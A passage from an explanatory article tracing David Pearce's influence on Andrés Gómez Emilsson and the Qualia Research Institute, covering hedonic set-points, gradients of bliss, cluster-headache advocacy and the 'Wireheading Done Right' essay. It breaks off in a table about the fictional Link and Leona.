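# David Pearce's influence on Andrés Gómez Emilsson: abolishing suffering, gradients of bliss and "Wireheading Done Right"

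## The two thinkers and the record of influence

David Pearce is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. Andrés Gómez Emilsson is a Mexican-born consciousness researcher and the president of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small non-profit that is trying to describe experience mathematically and, in particular, to learn what makes it pleasant or unpleasant. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Gómez Emilsson read Pearce as a teenager and later befriended him. Both want to abolish suffering, both have asked how permanently happy beings could still function, and both think that physics has to explain why experience comes in unified wholes. There is a fair amount of evidence about how much of this Gómez Emilsson got from Pearce, but its quality is uneven.

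Pearce, born in 1959, grew up near Guildford in a vegetarian family with a Quaker father. In *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher*, an interview with Sosis (2022), he recalls reading in his mid-teens about the brain's pleasure centres and learning that direct electrical stimulation of them does not lose its effect with repetition. He concluded that everyone could be happy all the time. Nobody he knew shared his enthusiasm, and he recognised the difficulty that a happy creature still has to respond to information. He won a scholarship to Oxford but never finished his degree, and he assumed his views were unpublishable until the web appeared. In 1995, soon after the drug selegiline had helped him recover from a long depression, he wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for replacing the biology of suffering, in about six weeks and put it online himself. Nick Bostrom,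 then a young postgraduate, read it and emailed him objections. In 1998 the two founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, to promote the use of technology to overcome human biological limits.

Gómez Emilsson was born in Mexico City in 1990 and competed in mathematics and science olympiads as a boy, taking first place in Norway's. At Stanford he earned a degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computational psychology, and co-founded the Stanford Transhumanist Association. He started the blog Qualia Computing in 2015 and published "Wireheading Done Right", his design for lasting happiness, there in 2016. According to Zuckerman's *History & 2021 Strategy* (2021), he incorporated QRI in December 2018 with Romeo Stevens and Mike Johnson, who had been blogging about consciousness separately. QRI has never been large, and had spent about $125,000 in total by January 2021.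 The podcast The Most Interesting People I Know centred its episode with Gómez Emilsson on why people can't be happy all the time, a question that could have come from Pearce.

### Valence, hedonic zero and the hedonic set-point

Both men use the concept of valence, or how good or bad an experience feels, throughout their work. Pearce usually calls it "hedonic tone." Valence belongs to the experience rather than its object, so one listener's experience of a piece of music can have positive valence while another's has negative valence.

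Hedonic zero is the point on that scale where an experience feels neither good nor bad. Pearce often illustrates the scale with schematic numbers that nobody has measured. HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), for example, gives today's human range as −10 to +10.

A person's hedonic set-point is the average level of wellbeing they tend to return to after good or bad events. Pearce compares it to a thermostat setting, which can be high or low. If two people with set-points of +3 and −2 are both promoted, both feel better for a while, but some months later the first is back at +3 and the second is back at −2, below hedonic zero, even though nothing in particular has gone wrong. Psychologists call this return the hedonic treadmill, and because of it Pearce expects social reform alone to leave people about as happy as before.

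### What Gómez Emilsson says he owes

Gómez Emilsson states his debt to Pearce most plainly in *Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, an undated interview with Joy. Its contents date it roughly to the second half of 2025 or the first months of 2026. Gómez Emilsson begins by saying that he enjoyed Joy's conversation with Pearce, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Joy, 2025), a May 2025 interview that marks the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary and shares its title. He also describes a campaign on cluster headaches, an extremely painful disorder, as something QRI is still preparing, and by mid-2026 that work had its own organisation.

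In it he says that he thinks he came across Pearce's writings at sixteen, which would be 2006 or 2007, and was shocked to find someone on the internet who made sense and was intellectually serious. He was recalling this some two decades later, but an earlier source supports the general picture. The podcast World Transformed, which hosted him when he still worked at a language-technology startup, introduced him as a good friend of Pearce's who had taken on "the flag of the Hedonistic Imperative". The same introduction attributes his turn from mathematics to consciousness, also at sixteen, to a "so-called mystical experience" and doesn't connect it to Pearce. Neither account gives the order of events, so he may already have been looking for ideas like Pearce's when he found them.

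Gómez Emilsson also tells Joy that QRI's research lineages are Pearce, Johnson and the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He credits all three with breaking the question of how matter could give rise to experience into smaller problems that someone might solve, where other philosophers stop at the question itself. He calls QRI's three goals (less extreme suffering, a higher everyday baseline, and an understanding of the extremes of pleasure) "deeply aligned" with Pearce's vision, which is a weaker claim than saying they derive from it. He adds that QRI does not work on genetics, Pearce's chosen tool. When Joy asks whether qualia research requires Pearce's view of physics and consciousness, he says no, though he is "very immersed" in it himself.

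Johnson, Gómez Emilsson and McGowan give a more specific account of QRI's lineages. They credit Pearce with the idea that the texture of an experience matters at least as much as what the experience is about, and with valence realism, the view that some experiences really do feel better than others and that ethics can rest partly on this fact. His entry is one of about ten, alongside those for Friston, the consciousness theorist Giulio Tononi and Buddhism. It does not mention his physics of mind, which is odd given how much Gómez Emilsson has written about it elsewhere.

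In the official writing of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), Pearce's influence shows most clearly in the vocabulary. In its answers to common questions, QRI says that within twenty years it wants to put Pearce's "paradise engineering" on firm academic ground, and it describes a perfect future without involuntary suffering, in which "gradients of bliss" animate all sentient beings. The last phrase is Pearce's, and QRI uses it there without attribution, as a familiar term.

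### Republished and reused texts

Qualia Computing has carried Pearce's writing for years, under his name. *Ecstasy and Honesty* reprints, with permission, Pearce (2004) on how a society that felt the way people feel on MDMA would be honest. *David Pearce on the Long-Term Future of Consciousness* contains an excerpt from his diary, Pearce (2008), in which he finds the scientific journals trivial next to the discoveries of the psychedelic chemist Alexander Shulgin. The blog also carries answers he first wrote for Quora, including Pearce, in *10 Ways Perception Distorts Reality*, and another on whether a person remains the same subject over time. These reprints show admiration for Pearce and what the blog's readers were given to read, but they don't establish agreement with him.

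"Some Definitions", posted on Qualia Computing in December 2015, is an extract from Pearce's paper on non-materialist physicalism. It is a glossary of terms such as physicalism, panpsychism and the binding problem. Readers could easily mistake it for Gómez Emilsson's own writing, because it opens without a byline or source note and gives Pearce's name and the paper's title only in the last line. Other signs that it is an extract are a reference to what "this paper" will argue, a pointer to a section 6 that the post does not have, and note numbers with no notes. Quoting it as Gómez Emilsson's view in his own words would be a mistake.

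It is still useful evidence, because one of its distinctions later appears in the Qualia Research Institute's own writing. Pearce separates physicalism, the view that the equations of physics describe the world completely, from materialism, the view that the stuff they describe has no experience in it. Many philosophers treat the two words as near-synonyms. QRI's wiki makes almost exactly the same distinction as Pearce, defining materialism as physicalism plus the claim that the world's basic substrate is not conscious. Pearce did not invent the position, and he credits the name "non-materialist physicalism" to the philosopher Grover Maxwell. But Gómez Emilsson had put Pearce's wording on his own blog three years before QRI was incorporated, so the distinction most likely reached QRI through Pearce.

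Pearce's vocabulary also spread to people around Gómez Emilsson. Wassinge and Amelin, two Swedish helpers of QRI, wrote a set of letters called *Qualia Production Presents*. In it, they caption a picture of two lumps of metal by asking what the lumps feel like from the inside if "non-materialist physicalist idealism" is true. In a 2020 conference abstract, Gómez Emilsson cites Pearce for a proposed experiment on the brain, but cites Galen Strawson for the argument that physical fields are made of experience.

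### The advisory board and the joint appearances

Pearce was one of the five original members of QRI's board of advisors, which Dion (2021) announced on 27 January 2021 in *Welcoming QRI's Board of Advisors*. The others were Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, the psychedelics researcher Robin Carhart-Harris, the blogger Scott Alexander and Shamil Chandaria, an adviser to DeepMind. A biography of Pearce on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, still listed him as a QRI adviser in September 2025. That is the latest confirmation, though such biographies can be out of date. His advisory role is weak evidence of influence, because QRI's main ideas were already in print when the board was formed, and Pearce advises several other organisations that work on suffering.

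The two men have also appeared in public together, or at least travelled to the same event:

- **2016, Tucson, Arizona.** They attended the conference The Science of Consciousness together, as Gómez Emilsson mentions in Qualia Computing's *Qualia Formalism in the Water Supply* (2018). Pearce presented his quantum conjecture about the unity of experience there.
- **16 January 2020, podcast.** Both were guests of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, for an episode on personal identity. Qualia Computing's *The QRI Ecosystem* lists it as "Identity and the AI Revolution".
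- **7 September 2022, video.** QRI published a long-form conversation between them, the Qualia Research Institute's *David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson chat about the nature of reality* (2022).
- **May 2026, Tepoztlán, Mexico.** Pearce spoke and took questions at a retreat, in a session that Gómez Emilsson (2026), in *Pearce in Tepoztlán*, wrote up.

The 2022 conversation covers the early days of HedWeb, the site where Pearce keeps his manifesto, and his old themes of abolishing suffering and the three "supers" of transhumanism (superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness). The two also discuss the history and philosophy of science, the nature of intelligence, anaesthesia, and field theories of consciousness, which locate the mind in a physical field such as the brain's electromagnetic field. Field theories have become a specialty of QRI. The conversation also covers empathogens,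 drugs such as MDMA that heighten warmth towards other people, and anti-tolerance drugs, which would keep the nervous system from adapting to another drug.

Pearce and Gómez Emilsson approach the problem of tolerance from different sides. As a boy, Pearce was excited by a pleasure that did not fade. Gómez Emilsson told Joy that with more money he would prioritize a large research project on tolerance above all else, because the trouble with MDMA is less the state itself than the way people get used to it and then feel worse. He named two leads, ibogaine for opiates and flumazenil for sedatives.

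In a garden in Tepoztlán, Pearce spoke to eight people for an hour about why anything exists. He conjectures that energy, charge and information each sum to zero across the world, and that perhaps the qualities of experience do too. He calls this idea zero ontology. Gómez Emilsson gives it about a thirty per cent chance of being right, and values it mainly as a way of thinking about his own problem, the laws of valence. If the qualities of experience constrain one another as mathematical truths do, then those laws can be worked out and not just measured. He fully agrees with Pearce that lasting happiness requires moving the biological set-point. The write-up of the talk is a reconstruction that Gómez Emilsson, a friend of Pearce's, edited with an AI model, so Pearce's wording in it may not be exact.

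### Shared views, and what came from Johnson

Some of the views the two men share do not show that Pearce influenced Gómez Emilsson. Both think that people never perceive the outside world directly, but live inside a simulation that the brain runs. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) names Steven Lehar, an independent researcher on perception, as its intellectual lineage for this view. *Welcoming Steven Lehar as a QRI Lineage* mentions Pearce only as one current proponent of an idea that goes back to Kant. Gómez Emilsson could have learned it from any of many authors.

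Johnson proposed the symmetry theory of valence, the idea most closely associated with QRI, in his short 2016 book *Principia Qualia*, according to his blog Opentheory. He first assumes that every conscious experience has a corresponding mathematical object with exactly the same structure, so that each feature of the experience matches a feature of the object. He modeled this assumption on Tononi's integrated information theory. He next supposes that valence corresponds to something simple in that object, and guesses that it is the object's symmetry, meaning roughly how much of it stays the same under a transformation such as a rotation or a shift. If he is right, a more symmetrical object corresponds to a more pleasant experience.

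An obvious worry is that some unpleasant sensations are very simple, and simple things tend to be symmetrical. Johnson and colleagues report his answer, which is that the opposite of symmetry here is the presence of several incompatible symmetries, like two notes that clash, rather than the absence of symmetry. This deals with the counterexample but makes the theory harder to test, since a defender can now explain a bad feeling by too little symmetry or by the wrong combination of symmetries. Testing the theory requires specifying in advance which combinations clash. The three authors themselves call its original statement under-constrained.

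None of this appears in Pearce's work. He insists that valence is real and matters more than anything else, and he wants to change the genes that set its usual level. Johnson asked what valence is, physically and mathematically. Gómez Emilsson told Joy that the link between happiness and harmony was a key observation when the three founders started QRI, and that Johnson originated the theory, which QRI then developed. Johnson also drew up the list of eight sub-problems into which QRI divides the study of consciousness. QRI has kept his framework since he left.

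### Pearce on Gómez Emilsson

Pearce's own remarks about Gómez Emilsson are warm and brief. In the 2025 interview with Joy he calls him "my friend" and a "shining example" of the few people who can talk lucidly about psychedelic experiences. In his HedWeb posts (2026) he offers "kudos" to Gómez Emilsson and his team for spinning off ClusterFree, the cluster-headache campaign. He doesn't say in either place that he changed his mind about anything.

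The dates also suggest that the influence ran from Pearce to Gómez Emilsson. Pearce traces his physics of mind to a book by the philosopher Michael Lockwood that he read in 1991, when Gómez Emilsson was a baby, and he published his manifesto when Gómez Emilsson was about five. Pearce also does not seem to have adopted QRI's central theory, the symmetry theory. He told Joy that science still has no "Rosetta Stone" for reading off the feel of an experience from the equations of physics. The symmetry theory is an attempt to do part of this, and Pearce, as an adviser to QRI, might have been expected to mention it if he thought it had succeeded.

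## Abolishing suffering while keeping degrees of happiness

Pearce thinks humanity can get rid of suffering without first working out how every physical state corresponds to an experience. He told Joy that we only need to find out which physical conditions produce experiences below hedonic zero, and then prevent those conditions. Anaesthetists already work this way. He calls the project abolitionism, and on HedWeb he describes it as replacing the biology of involuntary suffering with "life animated entirely by gradients of bliss". His argument has four steps: suffering is bad enough that we should end it, genes largely determine how much people suffer, biotechnology can change those genes, and creatures can stay motivated without suffering.

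### Why end suffering, and why through genes

In the second chapter of his manifesto, published on HedWeb, Pearce begins with practical reasons and leaves the moral ones for later. People spend much of their time trying to be happy and mostly fail, because the hedonic treadmill returns them to their set-point. Anyone who wants happiness therefore has a reason to change their biology, if that is the only method that works. The argument relies on psychological hedonism, the theory that people act to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Pearce's evidence is partly introspective. He says he has never caught himself choosing one option while the thought of another was clearly more satisfying. He concedes that an argument resting on introspection looks "extremely weak".

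The theory has another weakness. A mother who pays for her daughter's operation may well find the thought of paying more satisfying than the thought of refusing, but only because she wants her daughter to live. She would turn down a drug that made her just as content while her daughter died. But abolitionism doesn't need the theory. Nearly everyone wants less pain and depression, whatever else they want, and Pearce adds in the manifesto that once people can abolish suffering, keeping it becomes a choice they have to defend.

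As evidence for the claim about genes, *The Hedonistic Imperative* cites lottery winners and newly-weds whose joy soon fades. Twin studies give better evidence, but for a weaker claim. Bartels pooled them in 2015 and attributed about 36 per cent of the differences in people's wellbeing to genetic differences, which hardly justifies the word "largely". This matters less than it seems to, because heritability describes differences among people alive now, with their current genes and circumstances, and doesn't limit what a new genetic variant could do. Pearce only needs some genetic change to raise the set-point a long way without serious harm.

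Pearce expects parents to make the change, since few would choose to have a depressive child. But he has become gloomy about the timing. In 2025 he told Joy that routine gene therapy for mood is decades away at best, that the scandal over China's gene-edited babies has stalled the field, and that suffering will probably last several more centuries. For wild animals he looks to gene drives, engineered genes that nearly all offspring inherit instead of the usual half. He did not foresee them in 1995. They might free small, fast-breeding sea creatures from suffering before they free humans. The third step is still a forecast, because Pearce names no set of edits that would do any of this safely.

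### Gradients instead of a maximum

Pearce proposes information-sensitive gradients of bliss, meaning a life in which wellbeing rises and falls with events but always stays above hedonic zero. This variation is meant to answer the objection that a permanently happy creature would have no reason to do anything. The EA Forum biography contrasts it with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss", which would feel the same whatever happened and so could not guide anyone. In experiments, rats able to stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a lever do so for days, ignoring food and sleep. Pearce regards a human version as a legitimate choice for those who want it, but it isn't his programme.

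In a made-up example, someone is choosing between three jobs, and a change to her biology raises the felt value of each by 15.

| Option | Felt value now | Felt value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in a job she dislikes | −5 | +10 |
| Move to a tolerable job | 0 | +15 |
| Retrain for a job she likes | +5 | +20 |

The ranking and the gaps stay the same, because (a + 15) − (b + 15) = a − b. Her choice need not change even if she chooses imperfectly. In a standard model of noisy choice, the probability of picking an option with value *u* is proportional to e^(βu), where β measures how sensitive she is to differences. Adding 15 to every option multiplies every term by e^(15β), which cancels out, so the probabilities stay the same. She has as much reason to retrain as before, even though the worst option now feels better than the best one used to.

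This assumes that a gap of five feels equally large anywhere on the scale. But in Qualia Computing's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez Emilsson argues that Weber's law applies to pleasure and pain themselves, so the more intense two experiences are, the further apart they must be before a person can tell which is stronger. Someone who needs a difference of ten per cent can tell +15 from +20, but not +100 from +105. If he is right, people who raised their set-points very far would also need wider gaps between their degrees of happiness to tell them apart.

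Mood can also distort judgement. Pearce says that euphoric mania makes it hard to believe that anything could be wrong, and that it can bring grandiosity and financial excess. A high set-point is useful only if the person still notices bad news. Pearce does not address this in the essay that Qualia Computing reposted as *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), where he says that constitutively happy people would be unable to envisage using a doomsday pathogen. Perhaps they would not want to use one, but happy people can still be careless with dangerous things.

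Raising set-points has one clear advantage over trying to give everyone what they want. Pearce's example is the supporters of two rival football teams. No result can satisfy both sides, but biotechnology could raise the set-points of both. *Are Football Fans Irrational?*, published by the British economic research institute NIESR, found that fans were on average 3.9 percentage points happier than usual in the hour after a win and 7.8 points less happy after a defeat. Over three hours the gains add up to 6.3 points and the losses to 14.1, so with equal numbers of fans, people are less happy overall after a match. If everyone's normal level were 20 points higher, the losers would still rather have won, but even in their worst hour they would be 12.2 points above their old normal level.

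### Can a fall in happiness do the work of pain?

Choosing a job is an easy case because there is time to compare options. Suppose instead that someone touches a hot pan and her wellbeing drops from +20 to +10. The drop is as large as one from 0 to −10 and could carry the same information about her hand. But pain also interrupts whatever a person is doing. Someone at +10 still feels wonderful and might finish her conversation before moving her hand.

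Berg makes a more radical objection in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, arguing that valence is the measure of whether things are going better or worse for a creature's goals, and that whether this measure is positive or negative can't be separated from how it feels. On that view, the drop to +10 would itself feel bad, and a creature that never felt bad could not learn from its mistakes. Pearce could reply that an experience can be good overall even if part of it is slightly unpleasant, but this fits poorly with what he told Joy, that he wants to eliminate "even the faintest twinge of regret". His better reply is that some people's moods stay high however their goals are going, which is hard to reconcile with Berg's claim that valence and this measure are the same thing.

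The evidence from people who feel no pain is discouraging at first. In a 2006 *Nature* paper, Cox and colleagues traced the condition in three Pakistani families to mutations in SCN9A, a gene that pain-sensing nerves need in order to fire. One boy had earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof. The six relatives the researchers examined had all injured their lips or tongues, mostly by biting them in early childhood.

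Pearce's preferred case is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher. Habib and colleagues described her in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019, after she needed almost no pain relief following a normally very painful hand operation. She scored at the bottom of standard anxiety and depression questionnaires. She lacks a stretch of DNA near the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. Her blood contained unusually large amounts of anandamide. In 2023, Mikaeili and colleagues found in *Brain* that the missing stretch normally helps keep the FAAH gene active, and that its loss also changes the activity of many other genes.

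Cameron had a career and a family, so a very high set-point is compatible with an ordinary life. But she is weak evidence that gradients can replace pain. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her own skin, and her hip had badly degenerated before anyone found out. She is also only one person. Her cheerfulness and her painlessness may have the same cause, and if so, it could be difficult to reproduce her cheerfulness without also removing pain. Pearce accepts that researchers should study people like her for "non-obvious pitfalls".

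Gómez Emilsson prefers a middle position. He told Joy that people who feel no pain at all tend to die early, but that people in a "sweet spot", who have high pain thresholds but still notice serious damage, tend to be much happier from day to day. He gave no figures. This goal is more modest than Pearce's, because people in the sweet spot still feel some pain.

### What Gómez Emilsson wrote in August 2016, and what he didn't

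Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss*, which Gómez Emilsson posted on 3 August 2016, consists entirely of three paragraphs from Pearce's essay "Life in the Far North". The title phrase is also Pearce's. The post credits him at the bottom, but readers could take it for Gómez Emilsson's own account of the idea. In the excerpt, Pearce observes that cheerful, average and depressed people each think the others see the world wrongly. He predicts that our descendants' lows may be richer than our best moments and says that gradients of wellbeing could carry information at least as well as pain does now, but he offers no experiment to support these claims.

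Gómez Emilsson's own words appear only in comments under the post, dated January 2018 and signed "algekalipso". A reader had objected that powerful people would get the new biotechnology first and use it to dominate everyone else. Gómez Emilsson agreed that "bliss does not imply pro-sociality", and said that researchers must also find the states of mind that make people love other sentient beings and want to help them. This adds to Pearce's case, because Pearce reassures people that a higher set-point would not change their values, which implies that it would not change a tyrant's values either. Gómez Emilsson hoped that a safe and sustainable version of the MDMA state might change powerful people, and added, "But who knows. It's the best I've got".

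### From genes to cluster headaches

Of QRI's three aims, raising people's everyday baseline is the closest to Pearce's plan to raise the set-point. On Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson has called "genetic spellchecking", the removal of harmful mutations from embryos, one of the most promising ways to improve welfare, but he thinks basic research on consciousness and some practical treatments can help sooner.

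Gómez Emilsson starts with extreme suffering because he believes that the worst pains are many times worse than ordinary ones. He cites, among others, the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 kinds of insect sting him and rated the pain from one to four. Schmidt estimated that each point on the scale was about ten times as painful as the one below, so that ten honeybee stings equalled one harvester ant sting. If so, an hour at four is as bad as a thousand hours at one, and stopping a few terrible pains could do more good than slightly improving everybody's mood. But Schmidt's ratio and the answers to Gómez Emilsson's own pilot survey, which asked online workers to compare their best and worst experiences, are personal impressions, and people may well say "ten times worse" when they only mean "much worse".

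Cluster headaches are among the most likely candidates for the top of any such scale. About one person in a thousand gets them, according to Gómez Emilsson, and Qualia Computing's *12+ Reasons to Donate to ClusterFree* estimates that 70,000 people are in extreme agony from them at any moment. These figures imply that the average sufferer spends about thirteen minutes a day in an attack, which is plausible for a disorder that comes in bouts. ClusterFree wants governments to legalise DMT, a strong and short-acting psychedelic, for these patients, and expects to succeed in three to five years. Gómez Emilsson told Joy that a small dose at the start of an attack can reduce the pain from ten out of ten to one within seconds.

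Gómez Emilsson cited no trial for this, and the case for DMT rests mainly on patients' reports. These deserve attention because attacks usually last from fifteen minutes to three hours and don't normally stop in seconds. But people whose attack stopped are more likely to write about it, and expectation alone can have a considerable effect. When Cohen, Burns and Goadsby tested oxygen in 2009, patients were free of pain within fifteen minutes in 78 per cent of attacks treated with oxygen and 20 per cent of those treated with ordinary air. DMT needs a similar comparison. The nearest controlled evidence is for psilocybin, a related drug, which Schindler and colleagues tested in 2022 as a way to prevent attacks. Patients who took it had about three fewer attacks a week, but the analysis included only 14 patients and the difference from placebo was not statistically significant. Gómez Emilsson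 also says that DMT "doesn't harm your body in any way", which is too strong, since it briefly raises heart rate and blood pressure. A patient for whom oxygen fails might reasonably accept that risk.

### How much happiness counts

Pearce told Joy that he is a "lexical" negative utilitarian. Reducing suffering always comes first, and happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. He would refuse to let one child be tormented for the joy of a whole city, and he thinks it would have been better if life had never existed. Critics reply that he should therefore favour destroying the world painlessly. Pearce denies having any such plan and says that the world has no "OFF switch", which is a practical answer to an objection about principle. He would rather not discuss the subject, because it puts people off abolitionism, which they can support without sharing his ethics.

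Pearce argues that even a negative utilitarian should want superhuman bliss, because it would remove the disappointment of finding life less wonderful than one hoped. This argument doesn't justify going so high, since people who lived at a steady +1 and never felt disappointed wouldn't suffer either. Only the tie-breaker favours +20. His ethics does fit gradients of bliss well, however. Unlike Pearce, a classical utilitarian counts happiness and suffering on one scale, so must treat each dip from +20 to +10 as a loss and may end up wanting to turn everything into "utilitronium", hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

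In the 2018 comments, Gómez Emilsson called himself a "negative-leaning utilitarian" and credited Pearce with his philosophical grounding. He wrote that he had no illusion that happiness cancels out suffering. Yet he gives happiness more independent weight than Pearce does. In the article on logarithmic scales, he recommends "generating super-bliss" alongside preventing intense suffering, and suggests that people might build careers on it. He was writing for readers with many moral views, and he doesn't say how much bliss, if any, could justify a given amount of pain, so it is hard to know what he would say about the tormented child.

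They also disagree about when to explore peak experiences. Pearce took psychedelics when he was young, but he now discourages others from doing so until humanity has fixed its reward circuitry, because a bad trip can do lasting damage. Gómez Emilsson thinks these experiences are worth studying now, and told Joy that QRI was planning another retreat to study them.

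## The design proposed in "Wireheading Done Right"

Wireheading means changing one's own reward system directly to feel good. The name comes from experiments in which scientists ran wires into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Philosophers mostly bring it up as an objection to hedonism, which seems to imply that everyone should have such a wire. Gómez Emilsson (2016) defends the idea in *Wireheading Done Right*, posted on 20 August. He thinks people could make themselves happy all the time without coming to regret it, provided they kept moving between different kinds of happiness and could still earn a living.

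### Three kinds of euphoria

A year earlier he had studied how the effects of psychotropic drugs differ, and three of the six main dimensions he found were kinds of pleasure. Fast euphoria is the excitement of stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something wonderful. Slow euphoria is the contentment of opioids or a hug from someone you love. Spiritual euphoria concerns how a person sees "the big picture". People seek it through philosophy, religious practice or psychedelics, and it changes less often than the other two.

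Psychologists usually describe moods by valence and arousal, where arousal means how energetic or activated someone feels. Gómez Emilsson points out that fast and slow euphoria are these same two axes rotated by 45 degrees:

fast = (valence + arousal) / √2

slow = (valence − arousal) / √2

A runner who has just won a race, at +4 on both scales, has a fast euphoria of about 5.7 and a slow euphoria of 0. In a hot bath that evening, with valence still at +4 but arousal at −4, she has the reverse. (One caption in the essay gives the rotation as 90 degrees, but that would only swap valence and arousal.)

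The rotation makes the opposites easier to see, though it adds no information. The opposite of fast euphoria is feeling bad with little energy, as in depression, and the opposite of slow euphoria is feeling bad with a lot of energy, as in anxiety. People also differ in which kind of euphoria comes easily to them. Gómez Emilsson cites a study by Peter Kuppens in which about 30 per cent of people felt better when their energy was high, 30 per cent felt better when it was low, and 40 per cent showed no pattern. Enabling everybody to enjoy both kinds would require changing some people's temperaments a good deal.

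### Why moods return to a set-point

For the hedonic treadmill, Gómez Emilsson uses a model that Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove published in 2011. Its central equation, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, originally described a particle slowed by friction:

dX = θ(μ − X)dt + σdW

X is the person's present mood, dX is its change over a very short time dt, and μ is the set-point. Mood tends to fall when X is above μ, which makes the bracket negative, and to rise when X is below μ. θ measures the strength of this pull toward μ. The last term represents unpredictable changes, where dW is a random nudge with variance dt, as likely to go up as down, and σ sets the size of the nudges. When the equation covers both valence and arousal, X and μ become pairs of numbers and θ and σ become matrices.

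Suppose a woman's set-point is +3, good news lifts her to +9, and θ is 0.1 per day. Ignoring the nudges, the gap between her current level and her set-point halves about every seven days, so she is at +6 after a week and below +4 after three weeks.

The nudges also matter, because in the long run they spread her moods around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√(2θ). If that deviation is 3, she spends about 16 per cent of her time below hedonic zero. Raising her set-point to +6 and changing nothing else would cut this to about 2 per cent. Pearce's programme amounts to raising μ, whereas a pay rise pushes only X. Smaller nudges would also help some people, such as the very happy neurotics Gómez Emilsson describes, whose trouble is that their good moods are short and unpredictable.

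### What 176 emotion words showed

Between 2012 and 2014, Gómez Emilsson studied how people move from one mood to another, first for a company called Kanjoya and then for his master's thesis. The data came from hundreds of thousands of users of the Experience Project, a social network that has since closed. Users could pick one of 176 words for their mood, rate its intensity from 1 to 5 and explain it. He calculated how likely people were to move from each word to every other, then grouped the words so that moods within a group led mostly to one another.

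"Calm" and "tired" were hubs that people passed through on the way to almost any other mood. "Hopeful" and "relieved" were gateways from depressive moods to positive ones. "Blessed", "blissful" and "loved" predicted unusually long stays among the positive moods, and people who gave religious or spiritual reasons for their mood also tended to stay there longer than most. He guessed that spiritual euphoria lets a lucky few partly escape the hedonic treadmill, but doubted that this would work for everyone.

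The finding about long stays is the essay's only evidence that an everyday mood can resist the hedonic treadmill, and it is weak. A woman with a high set-point is more likely both to call herself blessed today and to be happy next week, even if feeling blessed does nothing to keep her happy. Gómez Emilsson also doesn't say how much longer the stays were.

In a 2014 conference paper on the same data, *Sentiment Expression Conditioned by Affective Transitions and Social Forces*, Sudhof, Gómez Emilsson and colleagues tested whether software could guess a writer's mood from the text of a post more accurately if it also took account of the order of moods. This raised the overall score for specific emotions only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Moods do follow patterns, but knowing the previous mood adds little to what software can already guess from the text. Their slides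 describe 2 million posts and include diagrams for "hopeful" and "blessed", but give no measurements of how long positive moods last.

Thornton and Tamir (2017), in *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions*, compared the Experience Project data with people's guesses about which emotions follow which, and found that the guesses were accurate. But Thornton, in *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics*, calls a dataset from Sudhof's team "not-quite-experience-sampling". In experience sampling, researchers contact people repeatedly during the day. Users of the site posted when they felt like it, so someone whose happiness had faded may not have posted.

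"Hopeful" has better support as a gateway. *Empath* (2026), a study of crisis counselling by text message, found that the most common step towards recovery was from hopeless to hopeful. People in a neutral state moved to a positive emotion 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 per cent for people in a negative one. A counsellor was trying to help them, so these figures may not hold for people without that help.

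### Where wireheading goes wrong

Gómez Emilsson names three mistakes: ignoring the body's negative feedback, getting stuck in one kind of euphoria, and becoming a pure replicator.

Negative feedback takes two forms. Tolerance weakens a pleasure with each use, and withdrawal brings on its opposite. Withdrawal from too much stimulation causes long, low-level depression, and withdrawal from too much calm causes long, low-level anxiety. Because nobody can yet control these reactions, Gómez Emilsson rules out amphetamines, traditional opioids, barbiturates and drugs like MDMA as ways of raising the set-point. Psychedelic bliss doesn't seem to cause craving or withdrawal, but it is unreliable, and psychedelics can cause extreme suffering as well as extreme pleasure.

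Electrodes appear to avoid both tolerance and withdrawal, but the evidence that the pleasure doesn't fade is open to doubt. In HedWeb's 1999 essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce writes that stimulation of the pleasure centres "never palls". He reports that rats press the lever up to 10,000 times an hour and will cross a powerfully electrified grid to reach it. This shows that the rats want more stimulation, not that they enjoy it as much as before. Pearce himself mentions the view that dopamine drives wanting while opioids produce the pleasure. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain, who at worst stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Her need for a stronger current suggests that the pleasure did fade.

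Even a pleasure without tolerance could trap people. Gómez Emilsson considers fast euphoria the hardest to manage because it reinforces whatever the person is doing. People on methamphetamine, for example, may spend tens of hours on one game or one piece of music. Fast euphoria also changes whom people think of as themselves. Identifying with a future self leads people to save for retirement, but someone on methamphetamine can hardly think beyond the present moment. He expects slow euphoria to be safer, and Pearce's comparison of two drugs in laboratory animals supports him. Rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin still ate and slept, while those with unlimited cocaine did almost nothing but take the drug and died within a month.

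A pure replicator is an intelligence that doesn't care how it or anyone else feels and devotes all its effort to surviving and copying itself. Gómez Emilsson's everyday example is a colleague on modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, who thinks only about income. His extreme case is the economist Robin Hanson's imagined economy of copied minds, which work almost without pause in a neutral or unpleasant state and stop smiling if it wastes energy. Animals evolved to care about pleasure and pain because caring made them act. If future workers can pursue goals without caring about either, competition may favour those who don't.

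### Link and Leona

Gómez Emilsson proposes keeping some of the negative feedback but changing its effect. Each kind of euphoria still dulls itself, but it makes another kind easier to feel instead of bringing on depression or anxiety. He illustrates this with two fictional friends, Link and Leona, whose engineered genes take them through the same cycle every 24 hours.

| Euphoria | What overdoing it can bring today | Time of day for Link and Leona | What it makes easier |
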